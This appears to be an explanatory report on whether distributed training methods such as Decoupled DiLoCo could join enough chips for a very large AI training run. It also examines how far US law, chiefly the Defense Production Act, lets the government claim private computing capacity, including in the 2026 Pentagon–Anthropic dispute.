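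DiLoCo still needed a fast link when every site sent its whole model. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the model into fragments and exchanges them one at a time while training continues. In both versions, the sites must wait for the slowest one.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) removed that wait. A coordinating program on ordinary processors collects each fragment from whichever sites are ready, allows a short grace period for late sites, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more tokens. A site that breaks down drops out and catches up later.

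The bandwidth figures come from a simulation with a 5-billion-parameter model, eight data centres and steps of one second. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, ordinary data parallelism needed 198 gigabits a second and Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84. The method itself cuts the bandwidth about 60-fold, and rounding the numbers from 16 bits to 4 before sending them cuts it another fourfold. Rounding to 2 bits badly damaged the model.

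If the bandwidth needed between sites grows in proportion to the size of the model, the dense 41-trillion-parameter model would need about 1 terabit a second with training steps of 7.4 seconds. One fibre pair of the kind in Epoch AI's design carries 51 terabits a second, so bandwidth between sites would hardly matter.

In a real test, Douillard and colleagues also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips spread from the Midwest to the West of the United States. Training ran about as fast as with all eight groups in one data centre, whereas ordinary data parallelism over the same links was 10 to 20 times slower. They call the comparison with data parallelism somewhat contrived, because they had not reserved extra bandwidth, as a company would for a large run. NVIDIA's result shows how much reserving bandwidth can help.

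### Whether the model gets worse

DiLoCo can avoid the limit that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derived for ordinary training because it is a different calculation. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses earlier DiLoCo experiments to estimate that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computation. If the same curve continues, a run on 86 sites would need about 2.4 times as much computation as a run on one site to get the same result, and a run on 10,000 sites would need six times as much.

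Newer results suggest that training in separate groups loses less computation than the earlier work implies. Douillard and colleagues compared a 9-billion-parameter model trained by their method in eight groups with one trained normally. The eight-group model scored 0.2 points higher on average in text tests and 0.9 points lower in image tests. Their 5-billion-parameter model, which used between a quarter and a third of the computation, scored 5 to 7 points lower than the larger one. On that scale, losing a third of the computation should lower scores by about 2 points, which is more than the eight-group model seems to have lost.

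With 16 groups, the researchers' small test models performed slightly worse, though the researchers expect larger models to be less affected. The longest run behind these comparisons used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, about one seven-millionth of 2 × 10²⁹.

Volunteers and small companies have gone a little further, training models over the ordinary internet. For INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that took 6 × 10²² FLOP, the participants computed for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates. By late 2025, the largest such projects had reached about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated runs on many small sites and found that efficiency fell steeply as the number of sites grew. A project that wants a large share of the world's chips should therefore look for a few very large sites first.

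### Chips that fail

In a run with millions of chips, some chip is nearly always breaking down. If each fails once a year, 1.2 million of them produce a failure every 26 seconds. Douillard and colleagues simulated what this does to the share of chip time that goes into useful work:

| Simulated chips | One group, stopping at each failure | One group, carrying on without the failed part | Eight groups | Sixteen groups |
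|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

The new method's 88% compares with 27% for a system that cannot carry on after a failure and 58% for one that can. All the chips in the table are simulated. The real experiments ran on thousands of chips and imitated the effect of the failures on training. The researchers chose the failure rate, which they describe as aggressive.

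Researchers have found that a training run split across several groups of chips loses about as much time as one group would lose alone. By that rule, 12 million chips in 80 groups of 150,000 would do useful work 88% of the time. Splitting the chips into more groups reduces lost time but probably produces a worse model, and nobody has measured what number of groups would work best for runs of this size.

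### Chips of different kinds

Mixed hardware would remain a problem even with faster links. Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend each need their own version of the training program. Chips also differ in speed, and in ordinary data parallelism the faster ones have to wait for the slower ones at each step.

Decoupled DiLoCo reduces the second difficulty. Douillard and colleagues trained one model on two generations of TPU, using four groups of chips from each. The slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest, and they artificially added another 10% of variation in speed. When every group had to wait for the others, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. Without the wait, they did so 100% of the time, and the model was about as good. The grace period was essential, because without it the average score in image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7.

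Both kinds of chip in that test came from Google. Sites with different makers' chips could in principle also join, since they exchange only parameters and each could run its own program. Someone would have to write those programs and make sure they all train the same model equally well. That takes a lot of work even inside one company. Meta uses chips from Nvidia and AMD as well as its own. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a paper with 58 authors, describes what it took to train efficiently on the AMD chips.

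An urgent project would probably start with Nvidia's chips, which made up about two-thirds of the capacity sold in the last quarter of 2025. Google's chips, at over a fifth, would be the obvious second group, and Google already has the software to train large models on them.

### Power in one place or in many

Gathering the chips in one place would avoid most of these problems, but it would need a huge new supply of electricity. The 29 million H100e that could do 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days would draw about 31 gigawatts, even if they were as efficient as the GB200 sites in Epoch AI's design. The highest-capacity transmission corridors in the United States carry 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. The head of NextEra, the country's largest utility, has called one gigawatt feasible at some sites but said five would "take some work".

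Getting a grid connection would also take too long. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI. Companies avoid this wait by generating their own power, but when Epoch AI published its design, it knew of no planned AI data centre that would generate more than a gigawatt off the grid.

Chips that are running already have power, so a project that joined them by fibre would need almost no more. Chips in storage would need new power, but a distributed project could spread them across many sites that each have a little spare grid capacity. One study that Epoch AI cites found that the US grid could supply 76 gigawatts of new data centres if they cut their power use for about 22 hours a year.

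Companies still prefer large campuses when they can get them. A single site has fewer links that can break, and it lets the owner adopt future training methods that need more communication between chips. Epoch AI expects companies to turn to distributed clusters mainly above 10 gigawatts. Power and cooling limits are already pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centres, and suppliers such as Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to connect them across regions, according to Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*.

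### The share of the stock that one run could use

A reasonable estimate is that between a sixth and a third of the world's running chips could be joined for pre-training. The lower figure comes from six very large American sites, including Colossus 2, which together hold about 6 million H100e. Google DeepMind has tested training across at least that many groups of chips, and each site could easily hold a full copy of the model. In 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, the six sites could do about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days or 1.1 × 10²⁹ in 270. Leaving out Amazon's site, which uses Trainium chips, would reduce these totals by about a seventh.

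The upper figure assumes that a project could join all the large sites in the United States. The 86 sites that Epoch AI has documented well hold 44% of the world's AI computing power. If 72% of that power is American, the same share as for the world's whole stock, the American sites hold 32% of the running chips, or about 11 million H100e. These chips could do 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days and just reach 2 × 10²⁹ in 270, if nothing went wrong.

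Going from six sites to about sixty would nearly double the number of chips, but the gain might be small. On the pessimistic curve from the earlier DiLoCo experiments, the extra chips would help only as much as a 15% increase in computation. If the efficiency loss stays as small as in the 2026 tests, most of the extra capacity would be usable. Either way, the six sites alone could finish a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 50 days.

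Using more than a third of the computing power for pre-training would require adding small clouds, foreign sites and several more kinds of chip, each of which would make the run harder to coordinate. The reinforcement-learning stage is easier to spread across sites. For INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, more than 800 separate machines produced attempts at tasks, often using a version of the model that was a few updates old. A site could contribute attempts from a 41-trillion-parameter model with little more than 500 H100s, enough to hold the parameters at 8 bits each. In this stage, one run could use most of the 22 to 28 million H100e now running in the United States.

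## What US law lets the government do with private computing capacity

Rival companies control the largest American sites, so joining those sites in one run would take either their agreement or a legal power to override them. The US government has several such powers. Commentators often lump them together as "commandeering", but they differ a good deal in what a company has to give up:

| Power | What the company must do | Main legal basis | Status in early December 2026 |
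|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | Only what it agrees to | Ordinary procurement law | In force |
| Priority order | Accept a paid order and fill it before others | Defense Production Act, Title I | In force until 11 December |
| Allocation | Divide or reserve its capacity as the government directs | Defense Production Act, Title I | In force until 11 December |
| Requisition | Hand over property, or the use of it, for compensation | Defense Production Act, Title II, and a few older statutes | Title II ended in 1953; the older statutes have narrow conditions |

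A priority order gets the government served sooner, but the government still pays the normal price, and Congress has to provide the money. A stopgap law currently funds federal agencies only until 11 December. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*, the Pentagon can't use this money to start new programmes or sign multiyear contracts unless the law makes an exception. Existing programmes can keep ordering computing time, but a new national project would need its own funding.

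### Priority orders

Title I of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4511) lets the president give a contract priority over all others if the president considers it necessary or appropriate for national defence. A 2012 executive order delegates this power to different departments by type of resource. The Commerce Department handles most industrial goods and services, and the Energy Department handles electricity, so a project short of both chips and power would have to work with both departments.

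The Commerce Department's rules (15 CFR part 700) create two priority ratings for orders. A DO order goes ahead of ordinary orders, and a DX order goes ahead of both. The Pentagon keeps DX for a short list of programmes that the secretary or deputy secretary of defense has approved. If two orders with the same rating conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date comes first.

Each priority order must state its rating and a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count). The supplier has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. It may not charge more than it does for comparable ordinary orders. A supplier that needs parts to fill the order must pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so a cloud company could also get chips or electrical transformers ahead of other customers. Anyone who wilfully disobeys, including a company's executives, risks up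 to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a hyperscaler.

In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls this power the Act's workhorse and notes that the government regularly uses it for software and IT services. It probably covers cloud computing too.

A supplier can still refuse some orders. It must refuse a delivery date it can't meet and offer the earliest one it can. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, it may also refuse in these cases:

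- The buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale.
- The order is for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform.
- It provides the service only for its own use and has sold none in the past two years.

The exception for a company's own use could exempt many AI chips from priority orders, such as those that run Meta's recommendation models, because they never serve outside customers. A company that has sold some of its capacity must accept priority orders up to the amount it sold in the past two years. At Google, priority orders could by default claim the roughly half of its AI computing power that serves its cloud business. To claim the rest, the Commerce Department would have to switch off the exception or use the allocation power.

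Priority ratings also have no legal force outside the United States, so the Pentagon could not use one to compel a data centre in Portugal or the United Arab Emirates. It does have agreements with several allies under which their companies are asked to honour rated orders voluntarily.

### Whether a company must accept unfamiliar work

Title I also lets the president require "acceptance and performance" of a defence contract by anyone the president finds capable of carrying it out. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security have read this as covering products that a company does not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, disagrees, arguing that Congress would have had to state such a power clearly and did not.

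Baker's reading fits the sentence better. The clause gives the president this power "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which suggests serving the government before other customers with something the company already sells. The agencies can point to the word "capable", since a company can often do much that it doesn't do now. But the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so the agencies' long-held view now carries less weight.

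Another obstacle is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear words from Congress before accepting that the executive has a vast power. Rozenshtein thinks the doctrine gives a company a stronger defense as orders go further beyond priority access to an existing product. But it helps less under the Defense Production Act than under most laws, because Congress plainly wrote the act to let the president direct parts of the economy.

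### Allocation

The second half of the same provision lets the president control how companies allocate their materials, services and facilities, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent the president thinks national defence requires. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation can take three forms. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for priority orders that have not yet arrived. A directive requires it to take or stop a particular action, such as converting a facility to another use. An allotment limits how much of a resource may go to a particular use.

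The government used the power heavily in the Korean War to ration steel, copper and aluminium. Agencies stated their needs, received a share of the metals for each quarter, and passed parts of it to their contractors. The government has seldom used the power since, though in April 2020 FEMA used it to restrict exports of masks and gloves. Rozenshtein reports that Baker describes the law's broad wording as the kind that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

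The Commerce Department has narrowed this power in its own rules. It will allocate only if priority orders can't meet the need or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the economy. It must also spread the burden among suppliers so that no company gives up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. The department can amend these rules, but it would normally have to do so before acting against them.

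Congress added a limit of its own. The president may not use Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without first finding that:

1. the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and
2. the government can't otherwise meet defence needs without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship.

Title I requires these findings only when the government controls civilian distribution, so the Pentagon can place a single priority order without them. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) overstates the requirement by describing the findings as a condition for any use of Title I.

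The limit mentions only "material", so it is unclear how it applies to cloud computing. An AI chip is a material, but an hour's use of one looks more like a service. But the Act defines materials to include services ancillary to their use, so a customer who lost capacity could argue that the limit protects rented chips too. If it does, a president could probably make the first finding in 2026, because rental prices have risen and customers have reserved much of the capacity years ahead. The second finding would take more evidence, because the government would have to show why ordinary priority orders were not enough.

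### What counts as national defence

The Act's definition of national defence goes far beyond the armed forces. It includes energy production, homeland security, space, stockpiling, aid to foreign militaries, emergency preparedness, the protection of critical infrastructure and "any directly related activity". Both the Trump and Biden administrations used the Act during the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2026 President Trump determined that capacity to process and store natural gas was essential to national defence, which allowed subsidies under another part of the Act.

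Critics think the definition has few limits left. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls the Act "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" that both parties have used to support favoured industries. That complaint is mainly about subsidies, but the same definition governs priority orders and allocations.

Training a model for military planning or intelligence would clearly qualify. A general-purpose model meant to keep the United States ahead of China is a harder case, although a court would probably defer to the Pentagon if the Pentagon tied the project to a military programme. The Act gives the president wide discretion to decide what is necessary but less discretion over the means, and most of the serious legal disputes would be about the means.

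### What is left of the power to take property

The 1950 Act did once let the president requisition equipment, materials and facilities. Congress let that part, Title II, lapse in 1953 and has not brought it back. Three older laws still let the government take over certain private facilities:

| Law | What must happen first | What the government may take | Difficulty with AI data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
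| Wartime plant provision in Title 10 (long numbered section 2538) | War or imminent war, and a company's refusal to fill an order at a reasonable price | A plant that can make arms or "necessary supplies" | A data centre may not count as a manufacturing plant |
| Selective Service Act of 1948 (50 U.S.C. 3816) | A refused or unfilled order for articles that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme | A plant, mine or other facility able to produce the articles | Computing time is a service, and many models have civilian uses |
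| Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606) | A presidential proclamation of war or the threat of war | Facilities for communication by wire | The power covers sending messages, and training a model is a different activity |

None of these laws fits AI computing well. The Selective Service Act is the only one that applies in peacetime. The government could argue that a trained model is an "article" under the Act and that the data centre is a facility that produces it, but the Act's word "exclusively" would rule out a national project that also aimed to speed up science or help American companies.

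The Communications Act's definition of wire communication includes equipment and services "incidental to" transmission. That might cover a data centre that serves users over the internet, but it would be much harder to apply to one that spends three months training a model.

A president who went beyond these laws would face an adverse precedent in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Title II was still in force, but the government's lawyers dismissed its procedure as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had acted unlawfully, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

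Courts now mostly follow Justice Jackson's separate opinion in that case. Presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. Congress once provided a general requisition power, let it end, and kept only laws with strict conditions, so a court would probably place a seizure that ignored those conditions in the weakest category. The government could argue that the uncertain category applies because Congress has been silent about AI chips.

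The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use, but it gives the executive no power to take property, so offering to pay does not authorize a taking. If a taking is lawful, the owner can usually contest only the price, often after the government has taken possession. Compensation is normally market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay.

When the government temporarily takes over a business, it may owe the owner more than rent. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim, in addition to rent, the value of the customer routes it had been unable to serve. A cloud company that lost its customers while the government ran its site could make a similar claim.

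### The Pentagon orders cloud hours and another customer loses them

Suppose the Pentagon places a DO order for 100,000 H100e for 100 days, starting on 1 March, and the cloud company has 30,000 idle. The company has to accept if it sells that kind of service and can meet the date. The rules require it to change its schedule only as much as necessary, so it would use the idle 30,000 first and take the other 70,000 from ordinary customers. It could not take capacity from earlier DO orders unless the Pentagon's new order had a DX rating instead.

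The rules do not rank ordinary customers against one another, so the cloud company would choose which of them lost capacity. It might well protect its biggest customers and take the capacity from smaller developers.

Those customers would probably get nothing from the cloud company. The Act protects anyone who breaks a contract to obey a government order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court extended this protection to an aircraft maker that delivered airliners late during the Vietnam War because it had followed informal government requests to put military work first.

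Whether customers who rent computing capacity could win compensation from the government depends on what they had rented. In the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of steel plate, and a buyer named Omnia lost a valuable contract. The Supreme Court refused Omnia compensation in 1923 because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. In 1931, the Court ruled for International Paper, which held a right to use water from a canal at Niagara Falls. The government had diverted that water to generate power for war production, and the Court decided that this took the company's own property.

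A customer who buys computing by the hour resembles Omnia. Anthropic, which leases all of Colossus 1, looks more like International Paper if its contract gives it rights to particular chips and not just a promised amount of service.

The government's legal case is strongest when it orders cloud computing hours, because the service already exists, the company gets paid, and Rozenshtein treats this kind of priority access as well established. Very large orders would raise the hardest legal questions, because a government that reserves most of a company's capacity through priority orders is in effect rationing the rest.

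### The Pentagon orders a hyperscaler to reserve half its chips

This would be a set-aside, so the government would use its allocation power and would not have to order all the capacity at once. If all five hyperscalers reserved half their running chips, the total would be 11 to 14 million H100e. On paper, that is enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 270 days, but some of the chips would be abroad and others would be hard to connect.

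Title I's wording seems broad enough for the order, but the rules would complicate it. The Commerce Department would have to conclude that priority orders could not meet the need or would do too much damage. It would also have trouble justifying an order to only one company, because it has to distribute the burden fairly. If the limit on controlling the civilian market applies to cloud computing, holding back half the chips of the largest suppliers would almost certainly trigger it.

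The company might also ask for compensation. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had taken property when it required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop. The growers lost ownership of those raisins, but a hyperscaler would keep its chips and get paid for every order it filled. Its best claim would be for reserved chips that stood idle because the government had not yet ordered any work. No court has decided such a case involving computing power.

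The government would therefore have a good incentive to reserve only the capacity it could use soon. The Commerce Department would still need months to arrange a set-aside if it followed its rules, because it would have to find out how much capacity each company had and who was using it, then decide which civilian uses to spare.

### The Pentagon orders a laboratory to train a model it does not offer

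The legal answer depends on how new the model is. At one end, the government might want an existing model without the supplier's usual restrictions on military use, as the Pentagon did when it threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026. The government could argue that this is the same product on different terms. The supplier could reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no unrestricted version.

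The laboratory may normally refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms, but the allocation power lets the president set conditions. Rozenshtein thinks the allocation power's broad wording arguably favours the government. Charlie Bullock, who has also analysed how the Act applies to AI, considers neither side's argument "a slam dunk".

Retraining the model to remove restrictions learned in training looks much more like ordering a new product. The government's best argument from the Act's text is that its definition of services includes developing a critical technology item. But by default, a supplier may refuse work it doesn't perform. A developer that already trains custom models for customers would have a weaker objection than one that sells only finished models.

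A demand for a model a hundred times larger than any yet trained would go further still. The laboratory could plausibly argue that it is not "capable" of the work, since nobody has done it. It could also point out that it trains its largest models only for itself, though it later sells access to them.

Under all these versions, an order to a laboratory would not stop its researchers from resigning, because Title I excludes employment contracts. The laboratory might also argue that its training choices are speech and that the First Amendment protects it from having to build a model with values it rejects. Rozenshtein regards that question as unsettled.

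The nearest precedent involved Apple, which resisted the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make it write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of the requests because Congress had chosen not to give the courts such authority. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a general law about court orders that gives no specific power over industry, so it would start with a stronger case under the Defense Production Act.

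The government could avoid much of this dispute by ordering chip time and having its own staff or a willing company train the model. The law supports this far more clearly, but the project would lack the unwilling laboratory's people and unpublished methods.

### The Pentagon takes over a site

A peacetime takeover of Colossus 1, which SpaceX owns and Anthropic rents, would probably fail in court. Title I does not authorize taking over the building, and the Selective Service Act would apply only if the government had first ordered articles exclusively for the armed forces and SpaceX had failed to supply them. A presidential order without such a basis would closely resemble Truman's order to seize the steel mills, which the Supreme Court struck down.

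The government can condemn land for public use under ordinary federal law, but this would give it only real estate. Owners might dispute whether their racks of chips, which they replace every few years, count as part of the building.

During a war, or when one is imminent, the government could invoke the wartime plant provision in Title 10 if SpaceX refused an order for military work at a reasonable price. It would have to persuade a court that a data centre manufactures supplies. Judges might be more willing to accept that during a war over Taiwan than in a peacetime test case, although the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War.

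SpaceX could claim compensation for the use of its site, and Anthropic could probably claim compensation for its lease. In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the Supreme Court required the government to pay a tenant for the temporary use of a warehouse. If officials also copied Anthropic's models from the machines, Anthropic would have a separate claim, because the Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984.

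The government would rarely need to take over a site, because a priority order can give it the chip time while SpaceX keeps running the site. A takeover makes more sense when the owner refuses to cooperate, but then the government also has to find people who can operate the machines.

### How long the Act stays in force

Title I expires unless Congress renews it, and recent extensions have lasted only months. The Act lapsed after 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December, Congress extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

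The Act did not lapse again this autumn because a stopgap funding law moved its expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, as set out in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The Senate passed the stopgap by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and it became law on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. As of 5 December, the Act is in force, with six days left unless Congress extends it again.

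Congress was discussing another stopgap in late November, when the White House asked for exceptions for 22 Pentagon programmes (Rosenberg, 2026, *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*). Like the September law, the next stopgap would need a separate section to keep the Act in force, because funding alone would not do so.

A lapse would end the power to issue new priority orders and allocations under Title I, but a few sections of the Act have no expiry date. One protects companies that obeyed earlier orders. Another lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors and gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreements. The government could therefore help AI companies pool their chips lawfully even without Title I, if they were willing.

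The government could also fall back on the older laws, as it did during the Gulf War. The Act lapsed in October 1990, while American troops were gathering in Saudi Arabia. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush told agencies to use the Selective Service Act and the Title 10 provision to keep military orders moving. Those laws worked for physical supplies, but they would suit cloud computing less well because they deal with articles and materials, not services.

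### The reform bill

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would extend the Act to 30 September 2031 and narrow Title I. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 on 15 April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The House then adopted an amendment by Representative French Hill to renew the Act as part of its annual defence bill. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists the amendment among those passed by voice vote. Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA* reports that the bill passed 216–212 and would extend the Act through 2031. The Senate has its own defence bill, and the two chambers must agree on one text before it can become law.

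Under H.R. 7688, the president could use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This could stop the Pentagon from routinely placing priority orders for cloud time. It might do little to constrain a determined president, though, because the president declares national emergencies, and dozens are in force at any time, mostly to support sanctions. A company could still argue that a priority order for AI computing did not address the emergency the government cited.

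The version of the bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would also limit control of the civilian market to one year, plus up to 180 days if the president personally reported to Congress that the extension was essential. A draft amendment for the defence bill, which the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June, repeats the wording on extensions. A 270-day training run would fit into the first year, with about three months left for preparation.

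## How these powers have been used on AI so far

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used the Defense Production Act to expand production of medical supplies and vaccines, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. In March 2020 President Trump told the health secretary to make General Motors accept and prioritise orders for ventilators. The carmaker had already teamed up with a ventilator manufacturer, and within two weeks it had a $489 million contract for 30,000 machines, which it finished by the end of August. So no court had to decide whether the Act can force a company into unfamiliar work.

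Another pandemic case is closer to cloud computing. Catalent, which makes drugs for other companies under contract, had to prioritize COVID-19 vaccines in late 2020. Horizon Therapeutics therefore lost production slots for Tepezza, its drug for thyroid eye disease, causing a shortage that lasted into spring 2021. Horizon owned the drug but rented the factory time, much as Anthropic owns its models but rents most of its chips.

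GM could build an extra production line in a few weeks, but nobody can add millions of AI chips that quickly. A large priority order for computing would therefore mostly take capacity from other customers, as happened to Horizon.

### The 2023 reporting rule

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 applied the Act to AI training. It used a section that lets the government collect information from industry, and it left the priority and allocation powers alone. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about two things:

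- **Training runs.** They had to report any planned or current run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The report covered security measures, who held the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests.
- **Large clusters.** They had to give the location and total computing power of any cluster in a single data centre with a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations a second and fast links between its chips.

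The order did not specify which precision to use when measuring a cluster's peak speed, so its threshold is equivalent to about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic or half as many in 8-bit. Colossus 2's peak speed would be 15 to 30 times that threshold. GPT-6 Astra's training run was about ten times the order's separate threshold for training runs.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI places above 10²⁶ FLOP, came out the next month. The requirement therefore ended before any developer had released a model known to be large enough to trigger it, although it also covered training runs that companies were still planning.

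Companies that reported a cluster did not have to share it. But the Commerce Department would need to know how much capacity hyperscalers had, and where, before it could make them reserve part of it, and these reports would have supplied some of that information. Opponents argued that Congress had never meant the Act's information powers to be used for regulating AI. The repeal came before a court could rule on that argument, and it left the powers in the Act, so a president could bring the reports back while the Act remains in force.

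### Orders for power and grid equipment

In 2026 the Trump administration used the Act for energy. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an executive order in March let the Energy Department directly allocate contracts for energy needs under Title I. On 20 April Trump issued five determinations, covering grid equipment, natural gas, coal, petroleum, and large-scale energy infrastructure. They allow the department to make purchases, promise future purchases and help pay for new factories.

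The grid determination matters most for computing. The United States is short of transformers and circuit breakers, and large data centres need both. Between 11 and 19 million H100e may have been sold but not yet installed worldwide. More electrical equipment would help their owners start using them, but it would not change who owned the chips or whose workloads they ran.

Funding was a problem from the start. In April the Federation of American Scientists could identify only a few possible sources, including whatever remained of the $1 billion Congress provided for the Act in 2025. The Pentagon had asked for $30.4 billion for the Act in the 2027 budget, nearly 100 times the 2026 amount, but $30 billion of that depended on a separate budget bill. Even the full request would equal about 3% of what Epoch AI expected the world to invest in AI in 2026.

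On 5 August the U.S. Department of Energy replaced its internal rules for using Title I. The new *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026) sets out who may approve a priority rating and which offices must coordinate. It treats allocation much more cautiously than priority orders, calling any request for it "extraordinary" and requiring senior leaders to take part. Officials may also make extra checks before giving priority to an order for energy itself, because of the effects on energy markets.

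In principle, the department could allocate electricity to military sites first. A commercial data centre might then have to switch off its chips, but the Pentagon would still have no right to use them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic over the terms for military use of Claude, the company's AI model. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

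Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it could not alter a model or switch it off after delivery.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon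 contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the military, its partners or other agencies. Hegseth said the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, treat Anthropic as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

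The military already had working copies of Claude on machines that Anthropic could not access. An order of that kind would have changed what the Pentagon could lawfully do with those copies, and perhaps secured newer versions, but it would not have given the Pentagon any more computing power.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some, including the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Pentagon formally adopted the designation on 3 March.

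The court's order does not give the Pentagon's reason for choosing the designation over the Act. Legal risk is a likely reason, because lawyers disagree about whether the government can use the Act to force a company to supply an existing product on new terms. Hegseth had also told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, which would have made it harder for the government to argue that Claude was essential.

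The Pentagon may not have needed the Act in the short term either. Hegseth said Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. Anthropic had already offered to help with a handover, so nobody found out whether the government could have forced it to.

The two sides also kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The threats look at least partly like bargaining, and the Act was useful for that without being invoked.

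### Two rulings under two laws

The Pentagon based its designation on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each law in a different court. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim in the California case.

Lin found that the government's entire written justification was a four-page memorandum, dated after Trump's and Hegseth's posts. In it, the government warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. It dropped that argument once Anthropic had shown that it had no access that would let it do so, and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version, a risk that applies to any AI supplier. The government's remaining reason was that it did not trust Anthropic, largely because of the company's public criticism. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against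 protected speech.

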